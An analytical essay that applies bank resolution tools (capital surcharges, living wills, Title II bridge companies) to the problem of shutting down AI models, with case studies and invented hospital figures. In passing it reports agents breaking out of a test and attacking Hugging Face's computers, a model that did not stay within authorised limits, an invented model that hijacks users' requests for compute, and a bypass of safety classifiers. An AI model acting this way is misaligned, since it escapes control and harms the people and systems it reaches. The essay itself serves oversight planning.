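The nearest official measure for AI is in the European Union's AI Act, which sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Officials can also consider its reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But the Act covers the harm a model could do while running, whereas a score modelled on the Basel one would have to estimate the harm from switching it off.

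Size is the easiest category to measure and probably the most misleading, because the work that depends on a model matters more than the number of people who use it. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Someone who uses it to plan meals would lose a few minutes if it stopped, while a company that answers all its customers through the same model might lose days of business. The Basel rules score a whole banking group, which makes sense because a bank usually fails as a group. But a government can stop one AI model and leave the developer's other products running, so a score for the whole company would exaggerate the damage.

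Interconnectedness is harder to see from outside. A hospital may buy scheduling software from a company that uses another company's language-processing service, which sends the text to an AI model. The hospital may not know which model it depends on, or that it depends on one. Bank supervisors at least receive figures on what banks owe each other.

How often businesses change models gives some evidence of substitutability. A mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that 11% of companies building on language models had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. It put Anthropic's share of business use at 32%, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at 20%. These figures are now old for such a fast-moving market, and they don't show how hard switching would be in an emergency, because companies that are happy with their supplier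 may stay even if switching is easy.

Customers who can switch to another AI company still need it to have enough computers to serve them. If the company with 32% of the market stopped serving everyone, and its rivals had enough spare computers to increase their output by a quarter, they could take on 17 of the 32 percentage points. Almost half of the company's work would be left undone. The shortage would be much smaller if only one model stopped, because the company could run an older model on the same computers.

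A complex bank takes a long time to wind up because someone has to value and unwind its contracts. A model that only answers questions is simple to stop, but an AI agent may be halfway through moving a company's records when the order comes. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) compares stopping an agent to shutting down a process plant, which operators have to do in sequence. He also points out that many parties share control of an agent, so stopping it at one point may leave it running at another. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents.

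The Basel rules treat a bank's cross-border activity as making its failure harder to handle, because several governments have to cooperate. If an AI model's weights are in one country, that country's government can shut it down alone, and much of the harm may fall on foreigners who have no vote there. Foreign use therefore makes a shutdown more harmful for the world but possibly easier for the government that orders it.

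A simple average of the five categories would be a poor guide to the cost of stopping a model. If users can switch within an hour, it hardly matters how many of them there are. A rough estimate would multiply the quantities instead:

shutdown cost ≈ value of the work per day × share of that value lost × days until users recover.

Suppose a model supports work worth $200 million a day. If it stops without warning, users lose all of that value for five days, then 30% of it for another 25 days while they adapt to a weaker substitute, for a total loss of $2.5 billion. If they had a tested fallback that preserved 95% of the value during a ten-day recovery, they would lose $100 million, even though the model is the same size. Basel's cap on substitutability, whatever its merits for banks, would hide most of this difference if applied to AI models.

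### Two events that people confuse

Most comparisons with banks concern a developer's bankruptcy, which is a different event from the withdrawal of a model. If a developer can't pay its debts, its lenders, investors and suppliers lose money, but the weights still exist. A buyer or a court-appointed manager could keep the model running, and users might notice little. When a government or developer withdraws a model, users lose the service at once, but the company may stay solvent and sell them something else. One event can lead to the other, for example if a company earns most of its revenue from the model it has to withdraw. But because they do harm in different ways, evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

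The 2026 debate began largely with Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. On 4 August he asked, "is this industry becoming another too big to fail?", according to CNA's *Fed's Schmid says finances around AI buildout merit watching*. On 25 September he asked again about the whole network of firms and contracts, according to CNA's *Need to understand if AI "ecosystem" getting too big to fail*. He didn't claim to have the answer either time.

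*Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the big technology companies' AI spending commitments at nearly $2.4 trillion. Chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers also invest in one another, so trouble at one could spread to the others. Officials don't seem to understand these links well. In May the New York Fed (2026) asked a panel of outside advisers how to assess the risk from AI financing and where the leverage is. *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026) presents this lack of knowledge as a more immediate problem for the central bank than AI's effect on productivity.

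Steve Eisman, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, went further in October. According to Asianet Newsable, he called OpenAI systemically important and said its bankruptcy would immediately send the US economy into recession, though he didn't estimate how severe it would be. He argued that cloud companies and chipmakers have invested on the assumption that demand for AI will keep growing. He added that he wasn't predicting a bankruptcy, and that even a bad AI downturn would not be another 2008.

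In the same interview, Eisman said a price war was starting because customers could get open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for a tenth of the price. He said these models are not as good but are good enough for many jobs. If he is right on both points, OpenAI's bankruptcy would be very costly for its suppliers and investors, while withdrawing one of its models would do fairly little harm to many customers.

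Others doubt that AI companies are too big to fail. Leicht makes the fullest case in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*. It was written after OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" in November 2025 and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. Leicht argues that governments rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic value. The carmakers had many workers in an important state, and Lockheed, rescued in 1971, built weapons. OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would cast doubt on how strategic AI is. Much of the money had only been promised, and other companies could use the data centres. A rescue would also be unpopular because voters dislike AI.

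Two of these arguments concern whether politicians would want a rescue. Only the point about reusable assets suggests that a bankruptcy would do less harm, and it gets weaker as promised spending turns into buildings and debts. Leicht also concedes that the rest of the industry might not survive OpenAI's collapse. In August, Cyber Daily cited the economist Torsten Slok's estimate that the data-centre boom was less than half the size of the housing boom, though data-centre investment was growing faster as a share of the economy than housing investment had.

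It is unclear whether the government would rescue a bankrupt OpenAI, and the answer would tell us little about whether it would sanction one of the company's models. Even if a rescue were certain, the government might still be willing to suspend a model for a month.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model so far in two forms. According to Perez, the public version, Fable 5, used programs called classifiers to send any request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, through a programme run with the government.

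Three days later, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. The directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards, but it never published the directive or disclosed a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

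Access came back in stages. On 26 June the New York Times reported that the government was loosening its restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the demonstrated method, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it disappeared. Perez regards this as a structured reopening, with conditions based on evidence, and says that current legal provisions for stopping AI almost entirely omit this step. Planning for reopening also makes the threat of a stop more credible, because officials will find it easier to order one if they know what would allow them to end it.

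There is little public evidence of how much users lost during the 19 days. Most could use Anthropic's other models instead, but the cyber-defenders may have lost more. About fifty organisations had been working with an earlier version of Mythos since April, and an interruption could have delayed their repairs to vulnerable software.

Anthropic's claim that rival models had comparable abilities was a good reason to doubt that the order protected anyone. But if the claim was true, users could switch to those models, so the order did little harm. A developer that says its model is no more dangerous than the others will therefore struggle to argue that people can't manage without it.

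Stopping a three-day-old model tested the government's resolve far less than stopping one that businesses had used for a year or two would have. An older model is also more likely to be sanctioned, because evidence of misconduct tends to build up as more people use a model. Dependence builds up too, so by the time officials are sure that a model has misbehaved, stopping it may have become very expensive. If they act early, they have to rely on test results and a few incidents, and the developer can reasonably object, as Anthropic did, that nobody has shown any harm.

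Dependence is one of several obstacles to stopping an AI system. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 he kept, roughly 80% involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the analysis attributed this to a lack of legal authority or technical means. For agents and physical harms, the problem was mostly a lack of technical means. Lowering the cost of a shutdown would not have helped much in cases like these.

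### GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed its older models from ChatGPT for commercial reasons. They included GPT-4o, which had been available for more than a year. Users complained loudly. Many had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner and found the new model cold. Within about a day, Sam Altman said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and they soon did.

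GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on the usual tests, so an index of substitutability based on test scores would have predicted no trouble when OpenAI replaced one with the other. The people who objected cared about something the tests didn't measure. Business customers had much less to complain about because they could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

OpenAI had much less at stake than a government enforcing a safety rule. Its only reasons to keep GPT-4o out of ChatGPT were cost and simplicity, so its quick decision to bring the model back is weak evidence of what it would do with a dangerous one. The episode does show that a small group of devoted users can make a developer reverse a decision within days. OpenAI had been firmer in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and the company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.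 Users lost almost nothing then because they kept the earlier version.

In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, this time with about two weeks' notice. Most people had moved to newer models by then, and OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Despite protests, the company didn't reverse its decision.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a sanction for misconduct. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI gave up or postponed some revenue, and its competitors may have gained, but no customer lost a service because none had started using the model. OpenAI made the decision itself, with no outside order mentioned in the report, and could release a corrected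 version later. Holding back an unreleased model is therefore some evidence that developers will act on bad test results, but much weaker evidence that they would withdraw the same model after a year on the market.

### The reward for being hard to stop

Banks have a reason to make themselves costly to close if the cost makes the threat of closure unbelievable. In *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-To-Fail and to Become Systemically Important?*, Elijah Brewer and Julapa Jagtiani looked for signs of this in the wave of American bank mergers between 1991 and 2004. They examined how much more buyers paid for mergers that would take them past a size commonly thought to guarantee a rescue. They estimate that buyers paid at least $15 billion extra for the eight deals that took them over $100 billion in assets, or nearly $2 billion a deal, and that share and bond prices reacted favourably.

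The premium may also reflect savings on computers and branches, reduced competition, or the higher pay that managers of bigger banks usually earn. Bondholders can gain from a merger simply because the combined bank spreads its risks more widely. The thresholds help separate these explanations, since ordinary savings from size should not jump at $100 billion. But the $15 billion estimate is based on only eight deals, which were among the largest, so it is better evidence that banks valued too-big-to-fail status than of how much they valued it.

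The Basel surcharge works against this incentive by making size expensive. Whether the surcharge is high enough depends on how much too-big-to-fail status is worth. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and $1 trillion of debt whose interest rate reflects the chance of a rescue. A 2.5% surcharge would require $25 billion more equity. If equity costs the bank five percentage points a year more than debt, the surcharge costs it $1.25 billion a year. Goldman Sachs's estimate of the borrowing advantage before the crisis, 6 basis points, would be worth $0.6 billion a year to this bank, so it would do better to shrink. The IMF's estimate for 2009, 80 basis points, would be worth $8 billion a year.

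AI companies may benefit from seeming indispensable even if no rescue ever comes. Leicht argues that this impression helps OpenAI by giving politicians, who would not want to be responsible for a crash, a reason to keep supporting the industry. It also reassures the investors and foreign governments that the company needs for its data centres. He thinks the finance chief's remark damaged this strategy by prompting the White House to publicly rule out a bailout. Leicht describes what OpenAI stands to gain from the status, but he offers no evidence like the merger premiums to show what the company has paid for it.

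The same incentive probably applies to individual models, though nobody has measured it. A developer can make a model harder to replace by storing customers' histories in a form that other systems can't read, or by building agents that work only with its own tools. It can also retire older versions, which saves money but removes the fallback that made the Fable 5 suspension so mild. A developer may do this for ordinary business reasons and still make a government hesitate to stop the model. Unlike a bank that moves up a bucket, the developer faces no surcharge for the added dependence.

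## Living wills: plans for failure written in advance

Unlike the capital surcharge, living wills were meant to make a large bank easier to close. A living will is a resolution plan that a bank writes to show how it could fail without wider harm. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, seems to have coined the phrase in a speech in June 2009.

The collapse of Lehman Brothers showed what happens when a bank fails without a living will. *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* (Suska, 2016) reports that Lehman's officials estimated that winding the firm down might take six months with the Federal Reserve's support. Less than a day before filing for bankruptcy, they learned that no support was coming. The firm held more than 900,000 positions in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Most of its trading partners rushed to cancel, and because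 the contracts had no published prices, the two sides argued over what they were worth. In one dispute, Lehman claimed that a partner owed it $484 million, while the partner claimed that Lehman owed it $217 million.

### What American banks have to file

Section 165(d) of the Dodd–Frank Act requires living wills from large bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) and from other financial firms that regulators have designated systemically important. The law originally covered holding companies with more than $50 billion in assets, and Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018. The FDIC has a separate rule for insured banks. Since 2024 it has asked those with at least $100 billion in assets for a full plan and those with $50 billion to $100 billion for a shorter filing. Zhang's list of rules ends in August 2024 with new guidance for banks that file every three years.

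The plan must explain how the company could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly and without serious harm to the financial system. The company first identifies its critical operations, meaning the activities whose interruption would threaten financial stability, and the legal entities that carry them out. It then describes its ownership structure, which subsidiaries guarantee each other's debts, who its main trading partners are, and how its insured bank is protected from problems elsewhere in the group.

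The strategy has to work in three imagined economies, one normal, one bad and one very bad, each with about thirty variables projected three years ahead. The company may not assume extraordinary government support. The full, confidential plans reportedly run to tens of thousands of pages, which regulators have had to search by keyword. The public versions are typically 15 to 30 pages.

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC then decide whether the plan is "not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution". Neither Congress nor the agencies defined "credible" when they wrote the rules. If both agencies reject a plan, the bank normally has ninety days to submit a better one. If the bank doesn't, the agencies can make it hold more capital or cash, or restrict its growth and activities. After two more years without an acceptable plan, they can order it to sell parts of the business.

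These penalties punish poor planning, but they don't oblige anyone to use the plan. Under the statute, a living will does not bind a bankruptcy court or a receiver.

### Eleven years of plans

Between July 2012 and December 2023 the FDIC collected 914 plans from 163 institutions, a total that probably includes filings under its separate rule for insured banks. Filings peaked at 175 a year in 2014 and 2015, then fell as regulators let banks file less often and Congress raised the threshold for filing. Only four banks filed in 2020.

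In August 2014 the FDIC found the early plans of eleven large companies not credible. It said they relied on unrealistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and regulators would behave, and did not even identify the structural changes that would make the companies easier to wind down. The Federal Reserve declined to join the finding, so the agencies could not impose penalties.

In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC agreed to reject the plans of five of the eight largest banks: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, so only Citigroup satisfied both. The agencies published their detailed letters to the banks. They told JPMorgan that its estimate of the cash it would need after a bankruptcy filing covered only seven days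 and ignored the possibility that foreign governments would freeze its subsidiaries' money. They also said it had not analysed how it would close its trading positions if its main partners refused to deal with it.

That December the agencies found Wells Fargo's revised plan inadequate as well. They barred the bank from creating new international units or buying companies other than banks, and demanded a better plan by March 2017. Regulators were willing to punish a giant bank for a bad plan, perhaps because limiting its growth did not harm its depositors. The penalty is weak evidence of whether they would have let the bank fail.

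The Government Accountability Office found that companies spent between 55,000 and about a million working hours a year on their plans, at a cost of $500,000 to $105 million each. JPMorgan said that more than a thousand of its employees took part.

### Did planning simplify the banks?

The US Treasury argued in 2009 that living wills would encourage firms to simplify their structures. Several legal scholars agreed. Adam Feibelman, whom Zhang quotes, thought they "could represent one of the major innovations" of the reforms, and David Skeel expected that managers who had to describe the whole structure of their company might decide to simplify it. Monica Burks later described how the process had led one large bank to streamline its operations and shrink where it could.

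Others thought the plans were only paperwork. The economist Simon Johnson called the regime a "sham, meaningless boilerplate, and box checking". The legal scholars Nizan Packin and Adriana Robertson doubted that the requirement was credible. In *Pull the Plug on 'Living Wills' for Banks*, Michel (2016) objected that no manager can know which assets the bank will sell in a crisis, to whom or at what price. He added that the creditors, who would bear the losses, never see or agree to the plans.

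Suska points out that banks have a conflict of interest when they write living wills. A bank can borrow cheaply if lenders expect a rescue, and a convincing plan for its own failure would weaken its best argument for being rescued. A cynic might conclude that Wells Fargo preferred a plan that wasn't credible, as long as the penalties stayed mild. Suska also cites a study of the interest rates that investors charged the largest institutions, which found that investors' expectations of government support barely changed after the Dodd–Frank Act.

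That study is the most direct evidence on the question, although it can't separate the effect of living wills from that of the rest of the Act. The evidence that banks became simpler is weaker, mostly predictions and Burks's single example. Zhang accepts that planning may make banks a little safer but thinks the effect is negligible. He argues that the first few plans are a burden to write, but that by the tenth year a bank is mostly editing an old document. Regulators also weakened their own demands when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 and they set aside the plan it had filed in 2022.

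In the worked example earlier, a threat to close a bank became believable when the cost of closing it fell from 100 to 40. A living will lowers that cost only if it leads to changes such as selling a tangled subsidiary or moving a payment system into a company that can survive the parent's bankruptcy.

Suska concedes that living wills won't end the too-big-to-fail problem, but argues that they have more modest benefits. Regulators learn how a bank works and what else they should ask. Executives who have to imagine their bank's collapse may become less overconfident. And if officials approve a plan and then ignore it in a crisis, they can expect to be asked why. Suska would strengthen this last effect by requiring the government to explain any departure from an approved plan, or by publishing the whole plan within a year of the failure.

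### A shutdown plan for an AI model

The closest proposal for AI is in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which recommends that developers prepare a range of responses to a dangerous model already in use. A developer could block certain users, limit how many requests they make, remove a capability, forbid high-stakes uses or shut the model down. It also recommends that developers agree fallbacks in advance with customers whose work affects people's safety. The fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts with these customers should allow the developer to restrict the service.

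They also warn that a developer may become less willing to withdraw a model as customers build more products on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, before much could depend on either. A developer that withdraws an established model may lose business to less careful competitors and face claims from customers whose products stop working. The proposal covers only models that run on computers the developer controls, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

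Combining these ideas with the bank rules gives a plan that includes a list of the services that depend on the model, a tested substitute for each, the time needed to switch, a shutdown order and a schedule of rehearsals. This plan is an inference, since the bank rules were written for a different purpose.

The list of services is hard to compile because a developer knows its direct customers but often not their customers. Someone has to work backwards from each important service to the model behind it. Shelby's *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) recommends that financial firms do this and notes that their records of AI use are often incomplete, because AI comes built into purchased software or a single team adds it to a workflow.

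Shelby then sorts each use of AI by what would happen without it. The firm might be able to switch to another model, or fall back on staff or simpler software and accept worse service for a while. If it can do neither, the service stops when the model does. A firm can easily misjudge which case it is in, for example by counting on staff to take over when it has dismissed the people who used to do the work or they have forgotten how.

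The reason for the shutdown also matters when choosing a substitute. An older version of the same model is the easiest replacement, but it may share the fault. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a developer shuts down a model that hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power, and won't bring back any earlier version until it has checked whether they could do the same. A plan for a shutdown caused by a model's misconduct therefore needs at least one substitute that comes from another developer or doesn't use AI.

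The time to move to a substitute should be measured until the substitute's answers are good enough, which may be well after it starts answering. Shelby warns that an AI system can keep producing prompt, well-formatted answers while they get steadily worse, and that monitoring designed to detect outages will miss this.

The shutdown order is the sequence in which the developer would turn things off. The developer might first refuse new customers and stop agents from starting new jobs, then let jobs already under way reach a safe stopping point, and then disconnect customers as their substitutes become ready. The developer also has to decide in advance who can start the shutdown. In the hijacking scenario, the problem appears at night while the chief executive is asleep, and the security team shuts the model down on its own authority because the team's written instructions allow it.

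Keeping the model on for a few essential customers won't always be safe. In another scenario, the developer decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts and keep using the model.

### A hospital group, task by task

The invented figures below are for a hospital group that uses one model for five tasks. The notice needed is the time it takes to switch minus the longest gap the hospitals can tolerate, or zero if they can tolerate the whole delay.

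| Task | Longest tolerable gap | Substitute | Time to switch | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations | 1 hour | Older rule-based software, still running | 10 minutes | None |
| Sorting patients' messages by urgency | 4 hours | Nurses who read the messages | 12 hours | 8 hours |
| Drafting notes of consultations | 1 day | Doctors who type their own notes | 1 hour | None |
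| Booking appointments | 1 day | Another developer's model | 3 days | 2 days |
| Preparing bills for insurers | 4 weeks | Another developer's model | 2 weeks | None |

Only two tasks in this table need the model to stay on, and neither for more than two days. A regulator could allow those two to continue under close supervision and stop the rest immediately. Billing needs no notice because the insurers can wait. Checking prescriptions is the most dangerous task to interrupt, but it needs no notice either, because the hospitals kept the old software running. Without the table, the managers would probably say they needed the model for another two weeks, because that is how long the slowest task takes to move.

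Suppose the group rehearses the switch one weekend and finds that it takes 30 hours to bring in enough nurses, so message sorting needs 26 hours' notice, not 8. The managers can remove the need for notice by keeping a small team on call that can start within three hours. They can also send a few bookings to the second developer's model every day, so that the connection already works and staff know how to use it. If this cuts the time to switch to half a day, the regulator could order an immediate shutdown and every task would stay within its limit.

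The remaining weakness is that other hospitals may have chosen the same substitute. If forty hospital groups each plan to send 500 requests a minute to one rival developer, they will need capacity for 20,000. If the rival has room for only 5,000, it can serve ten of them. Each plan looks sound by itself, so the shortage is visible only when the plans are combined. In 2014 the FDIC similarly criticised banks for assuming too much about how others would behave. A regulator would need to collect the plans to find the shortage, and perhaps pay for reserve capacity to fix it.

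The hospitals have their own reasons to plan, since the model could also fail because of an ordinary fault or become too expensive. The developer has less reason, because good substitutes make it easier for customers to leave and for regulators to sanction the model. A regulator might respond as the bank agencies did with Wells Fargo, by stopping the developer from signing new customers for high-stakes work until its plan is good enough. That penalty would suit AI well because customers who already rely on the model would keep it, and no new ones could come to depend on it.

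### Duties that financial firms already have

Financial regulation in the European Union and the United Kingdom already requires some of this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes financial firms test their technology and manage the risk of relying on outside suppliers. Shelby notes that the Act covers AI systems that support financial services. Article 28 also requires firms to have exit strategies for outside technology that supports critical or important functions, with documented and tested plans to switch suppliers or bring the work in-house.

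British regulators require financial firms to identify their important business services, set the longest disruption each can tolerate, and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances. The regulator of banks and insurers also expects them to plan for leaving an important supplier in a hurry, which it calls a stressed exit. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system, so that regulators can supervise them directly. Shelby reports that commentators expect large AI and cloud companies to be designated.

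Two of Shelby's examples show how a firm can unknowingly lose its ability to stop using an AI system. A bank that uses an AI assistant to answer customers can fall back on its call centre only until it cuts the staff there to save money. Another bank replaces its fixed rules for screening payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the rules. This leaves it with no alternative, even though a review of the model's accuracy and fairness would find nothing wrong.

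These duties are meant to keep services running through breakdowns, whatever the cause. A bank that can quickly leave an AI supplier has less reason to oppose an order to shut down the supplier's model, so the same rules should make the threat of such an order more credible. The rules don't cover most of the other businesses that rely on AI.

### Six months to stop using Claude

The US government tried an orderly withdrawal in 2026. On 27 February, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those already relying on it six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Several agencies moved much faster. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to all its staff only in December, told them it was disabling the service and would preserve their past conversations.

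How easily agencies could switch away from Claude depended on what they had prepared. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that about 100 Treasury engineers had been using Anthropic's tools to write code. According to a spokesman, they moved to rival products easily. The State Department had built its internal chatbot to run on several models, so it could remove Claude and keep the chatbot. NASA had one chatbot in trial and another planned, and it wasn't clear that either had a substitute ready.

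The State Department's substitute was also a step down. NDTV Profit's *US State Department Turns To OpenAI Chatbot* (2026), citing a memo obtained by Reuters, says the chatbot would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now". The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls that model outdated. The chatbot stayed available, so a record of outages would show no problem, but staff may have received worse answers. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the difference.

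The phase-out is limited evidence about sanctions on AI models. The government was punishing a company over the terms for military use of its technology, and no model had misbehaved. FedScoop reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing business with Anthropic. Its other private customers could stay, however, so rival developers didn't have to take on all its customers at once. Many of the agencies' uses were new or experimental.

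Six months would be far too long if the model were dangerous. Suppose a misbehaving model does an expected $2 million of harm for each day it keeps running. Two weeks' notice would then allow $28 million of expected harm and two days' notice would allow $4 million, so a plan that shortens the notice from two weeks to two days would prevent $24 million of expected harm, before counting any benefit to deterrence. If the expected harm were $200 million a day, even two days' notice would allow $400 million, and officials would probably have to stop the model at once and accept the disruption.

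A long phase-out also gives the government time to change its mind. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had released more than three months after the order. In February the government's purchasing agency had announced that it was removing Anthropic from its purchasing schedule. By 17 September, three weeks after the phase-out should have ended, it had extended a deal that offered Claude to federal agencies for $1, as Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*.

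## Orderly resolution: removing the owners while the service continues

A living will describes how a bank could go through ordinary bankruptcy, but it isn't binding. For cases where bankruptcy would do too much harm, Title II of the Dodd–Frank Act lets the FDIC take over the failed company, keep its operations running and leave the losses with its shareholders and lenders. A similar arrangement for AI would switch off a misbehaving model while customers continued to get a service.

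### How the FDIC would take over a giant bank

Before 2010 the FDIC could take over an insured bank, but not the parent company that owned it or the parent's other businesses. In a large American banking group, the parent mostly owns shares in its subsidiaries and raises money from investors, while the subsidiaries, which include the insured bank and usually a securities broker, deal with the public. The subsidiaries often share staff, computers and funding, so closing one can disrupt the others.

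Bankruptcy is still the first choice for the parent company. Zhang lists five questions that officials have to consider before using Title II instead. Is the company in default or close to it? Would bankruptcy seriously harm the country's financial stability? Is there no private solution? Does the benefit to stability justify the losses of creditors and shareholders? And would a takeover limit the harm to the financial system, the cost to the Treasury and moral hazard?

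Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must then recommend the takeover, and the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the President. If the company objects, a federal court has 24 hours to rule. If the court misses the deadline, the takeover goes ahead.

According to the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024), the agency would then become receiver for the parent only, meaning that it would manage the failed company's affairs. It would transfer the subsidiaries to a *bridge company*, a temporary company that keeps them running. The parent's shares and unsecured debts would stay with the receiver. The FDIC calls this strategy "single point of entry" because it enters the group only through the parent. By 2019, all eight of the largest American banks had adopted the same approach in their living wills.

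Suppose a parent company owns subsidiaries worth $200 billion, which it funded with $100 billion from shareholders and $100 billion from bondholders. Bad loans then cut the subsidiaries' value to $70 billion. The subsidiaries move to the bridge company and stay open. The shareholders get nothing, and the bondholders share the $70 billion, mostly by receiving securities in the companies that emerge from the bridge. Depositors and trading partners should lose nothing, because their contracts are with the subsidiaries.

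The FDIC replaces the most senior managers and keeps the staff it needs to run the business. A short legal pause stops trading partners from cancelling derivatives just because the parent has failed, as Lehman's partners rushed to do. The FDIC then sells or winds down parts of the group and returns the rest to private owners, ideally as firms small enough to go through ordinary bankruptcy if they fail again. It expects this to take nine months or longer.

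Leaving the parent's debts behind makes the group solvent but brings in no cash, and frightened customers may still withdraw their money, so the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund. The loan can't exceed the fair value of the failed firm's assets, less a safety margin, and it isn't meant to cover losses. If selling the firm doesn't raise enough to repay the loan, other financial companies must cover the shortfall.

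American Banker's *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* objects that the fund is empty because the big banks' lobbyists defeated proposals to fill it in advance. The law doesn't require money in the fund, which works as a line of credit. But the article also argues that the FDIC would have strong incentives not to use it. Officials would have to ask the Treasury for a very large loan to a failed bank during a panic, and many voters would call the loan a bailout even if it were fully repaid.

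The European Union set up a similar regime with a directive in 2014. For the largest banks in the euro area, the Single Resolution Board in Brussels considers whether a bank is failing, whether a private solution exists, and whether the public interest calls for resolution instead of ordinary insolvency. It can also use a bridge institution. The main difference in funding is that European banks have already paid about €80 billion into a common fund. According to the FDIC, most authorities outside the United States also plan to resolve closely integrated groups through a single point of entry. Groups whose subsidiaries manage and fund themselves in different countries would go through several resolutions at once.

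Nobody has yet used Title II. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, conceded in April 2024 that there would be questions about whether the agency could resolve a giant American bank until it had done so successfully (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, said in a 2025 release reposted by Compliance Alliance that the bank failures of 2023 had shown how costly and damaging a bridge bank could be. He was talking about the older procedure for insured banks, but a bridge for a giant group would face at least some of the same problems.

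American Banker's *What will it actually take to let big banks fail?*, an opinion piece about the FDIC's plan, expresses doubt that any plan can change what investors believe. It argues that a large failure always hurts innocent people and that investors know officials can't bear to let this happen. This is a good reason to doubt that Title II makes closure painless. But in the earlier worked example, closing the bank only had to cost less than a rescue.

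### Taking away the option of rescue

The Dodd–Frank Act also made rescues harder. In 2008 the Federal Reserve had lent to Bear Stearns and AIG under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allows emergency loans "in unusual and exigent circumstances". The Dodd–Frank Act forbids such loans to a single firm outside a widely available programme. The Federal Reserve must also get the Treasury Secretary's approval, ask for more and better collateral, and disclose much more about its lending. Supporters thought Title II had made the old power unnecessary. Critics, as Zhang recounts, said Congress had left the Federal Reserve much less able to fight a crisis.

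Making closure cheaper and making rescue harder can both make the threat of closure more believable, but making rescue harder is much more expensive if bankers still don't believe the threat. In the worked example, a bank that expects a rescue fails once every 25 years, and a disorderly closure costs 100. If Congress bans rescues and keeps the ban, but bankers had expected it to give in, failures cost an average of 4 a year, compared with 1.2 a year for routine rescues. If an orderly closure costs 40, the same misjudgement costs only 1.6 a year.

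Bankers also have reason to expect Congress to give in. In 2008 the House voted down the $700 billion rescue programme, and the Dow Jones fell by about 7% that day. Congress passed the programme a few days later. A ban on rescues is therefore most useful as a supplement to a workable way of closing banks. If there is no such way, Congress may abandon the ban in the first crisis, or keep it and cause enormous damage.

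For AI, the equivalent of a rescue is leaving the misbehaving model running. A law could remove that option by requiring automatic suspension after certain kinds of incident. This idea is inferred from banking and would have the same weakness. If hospitals and power companies had no alternative, officials would be under great pressure to decide that the incident didn't qualify.

### Keeping the service and replacing the model

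Title II separates the parent, where investors hold their claims, from the subsidiaries that serve customers. An AI service also has separable parts, including the app or programming interface that customers use, their accounts and stored data, connections to other software, the computers, and the model itself. A regulator could in principle order a developer to remove the model and keep everything else.

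Orderly resolution is difficult for an AI service because the model itself does the work. Few customers would notice if a bank's parent company disappeared, but an AI service is useless without its model, so the service can continue only if another model is available to replace it.

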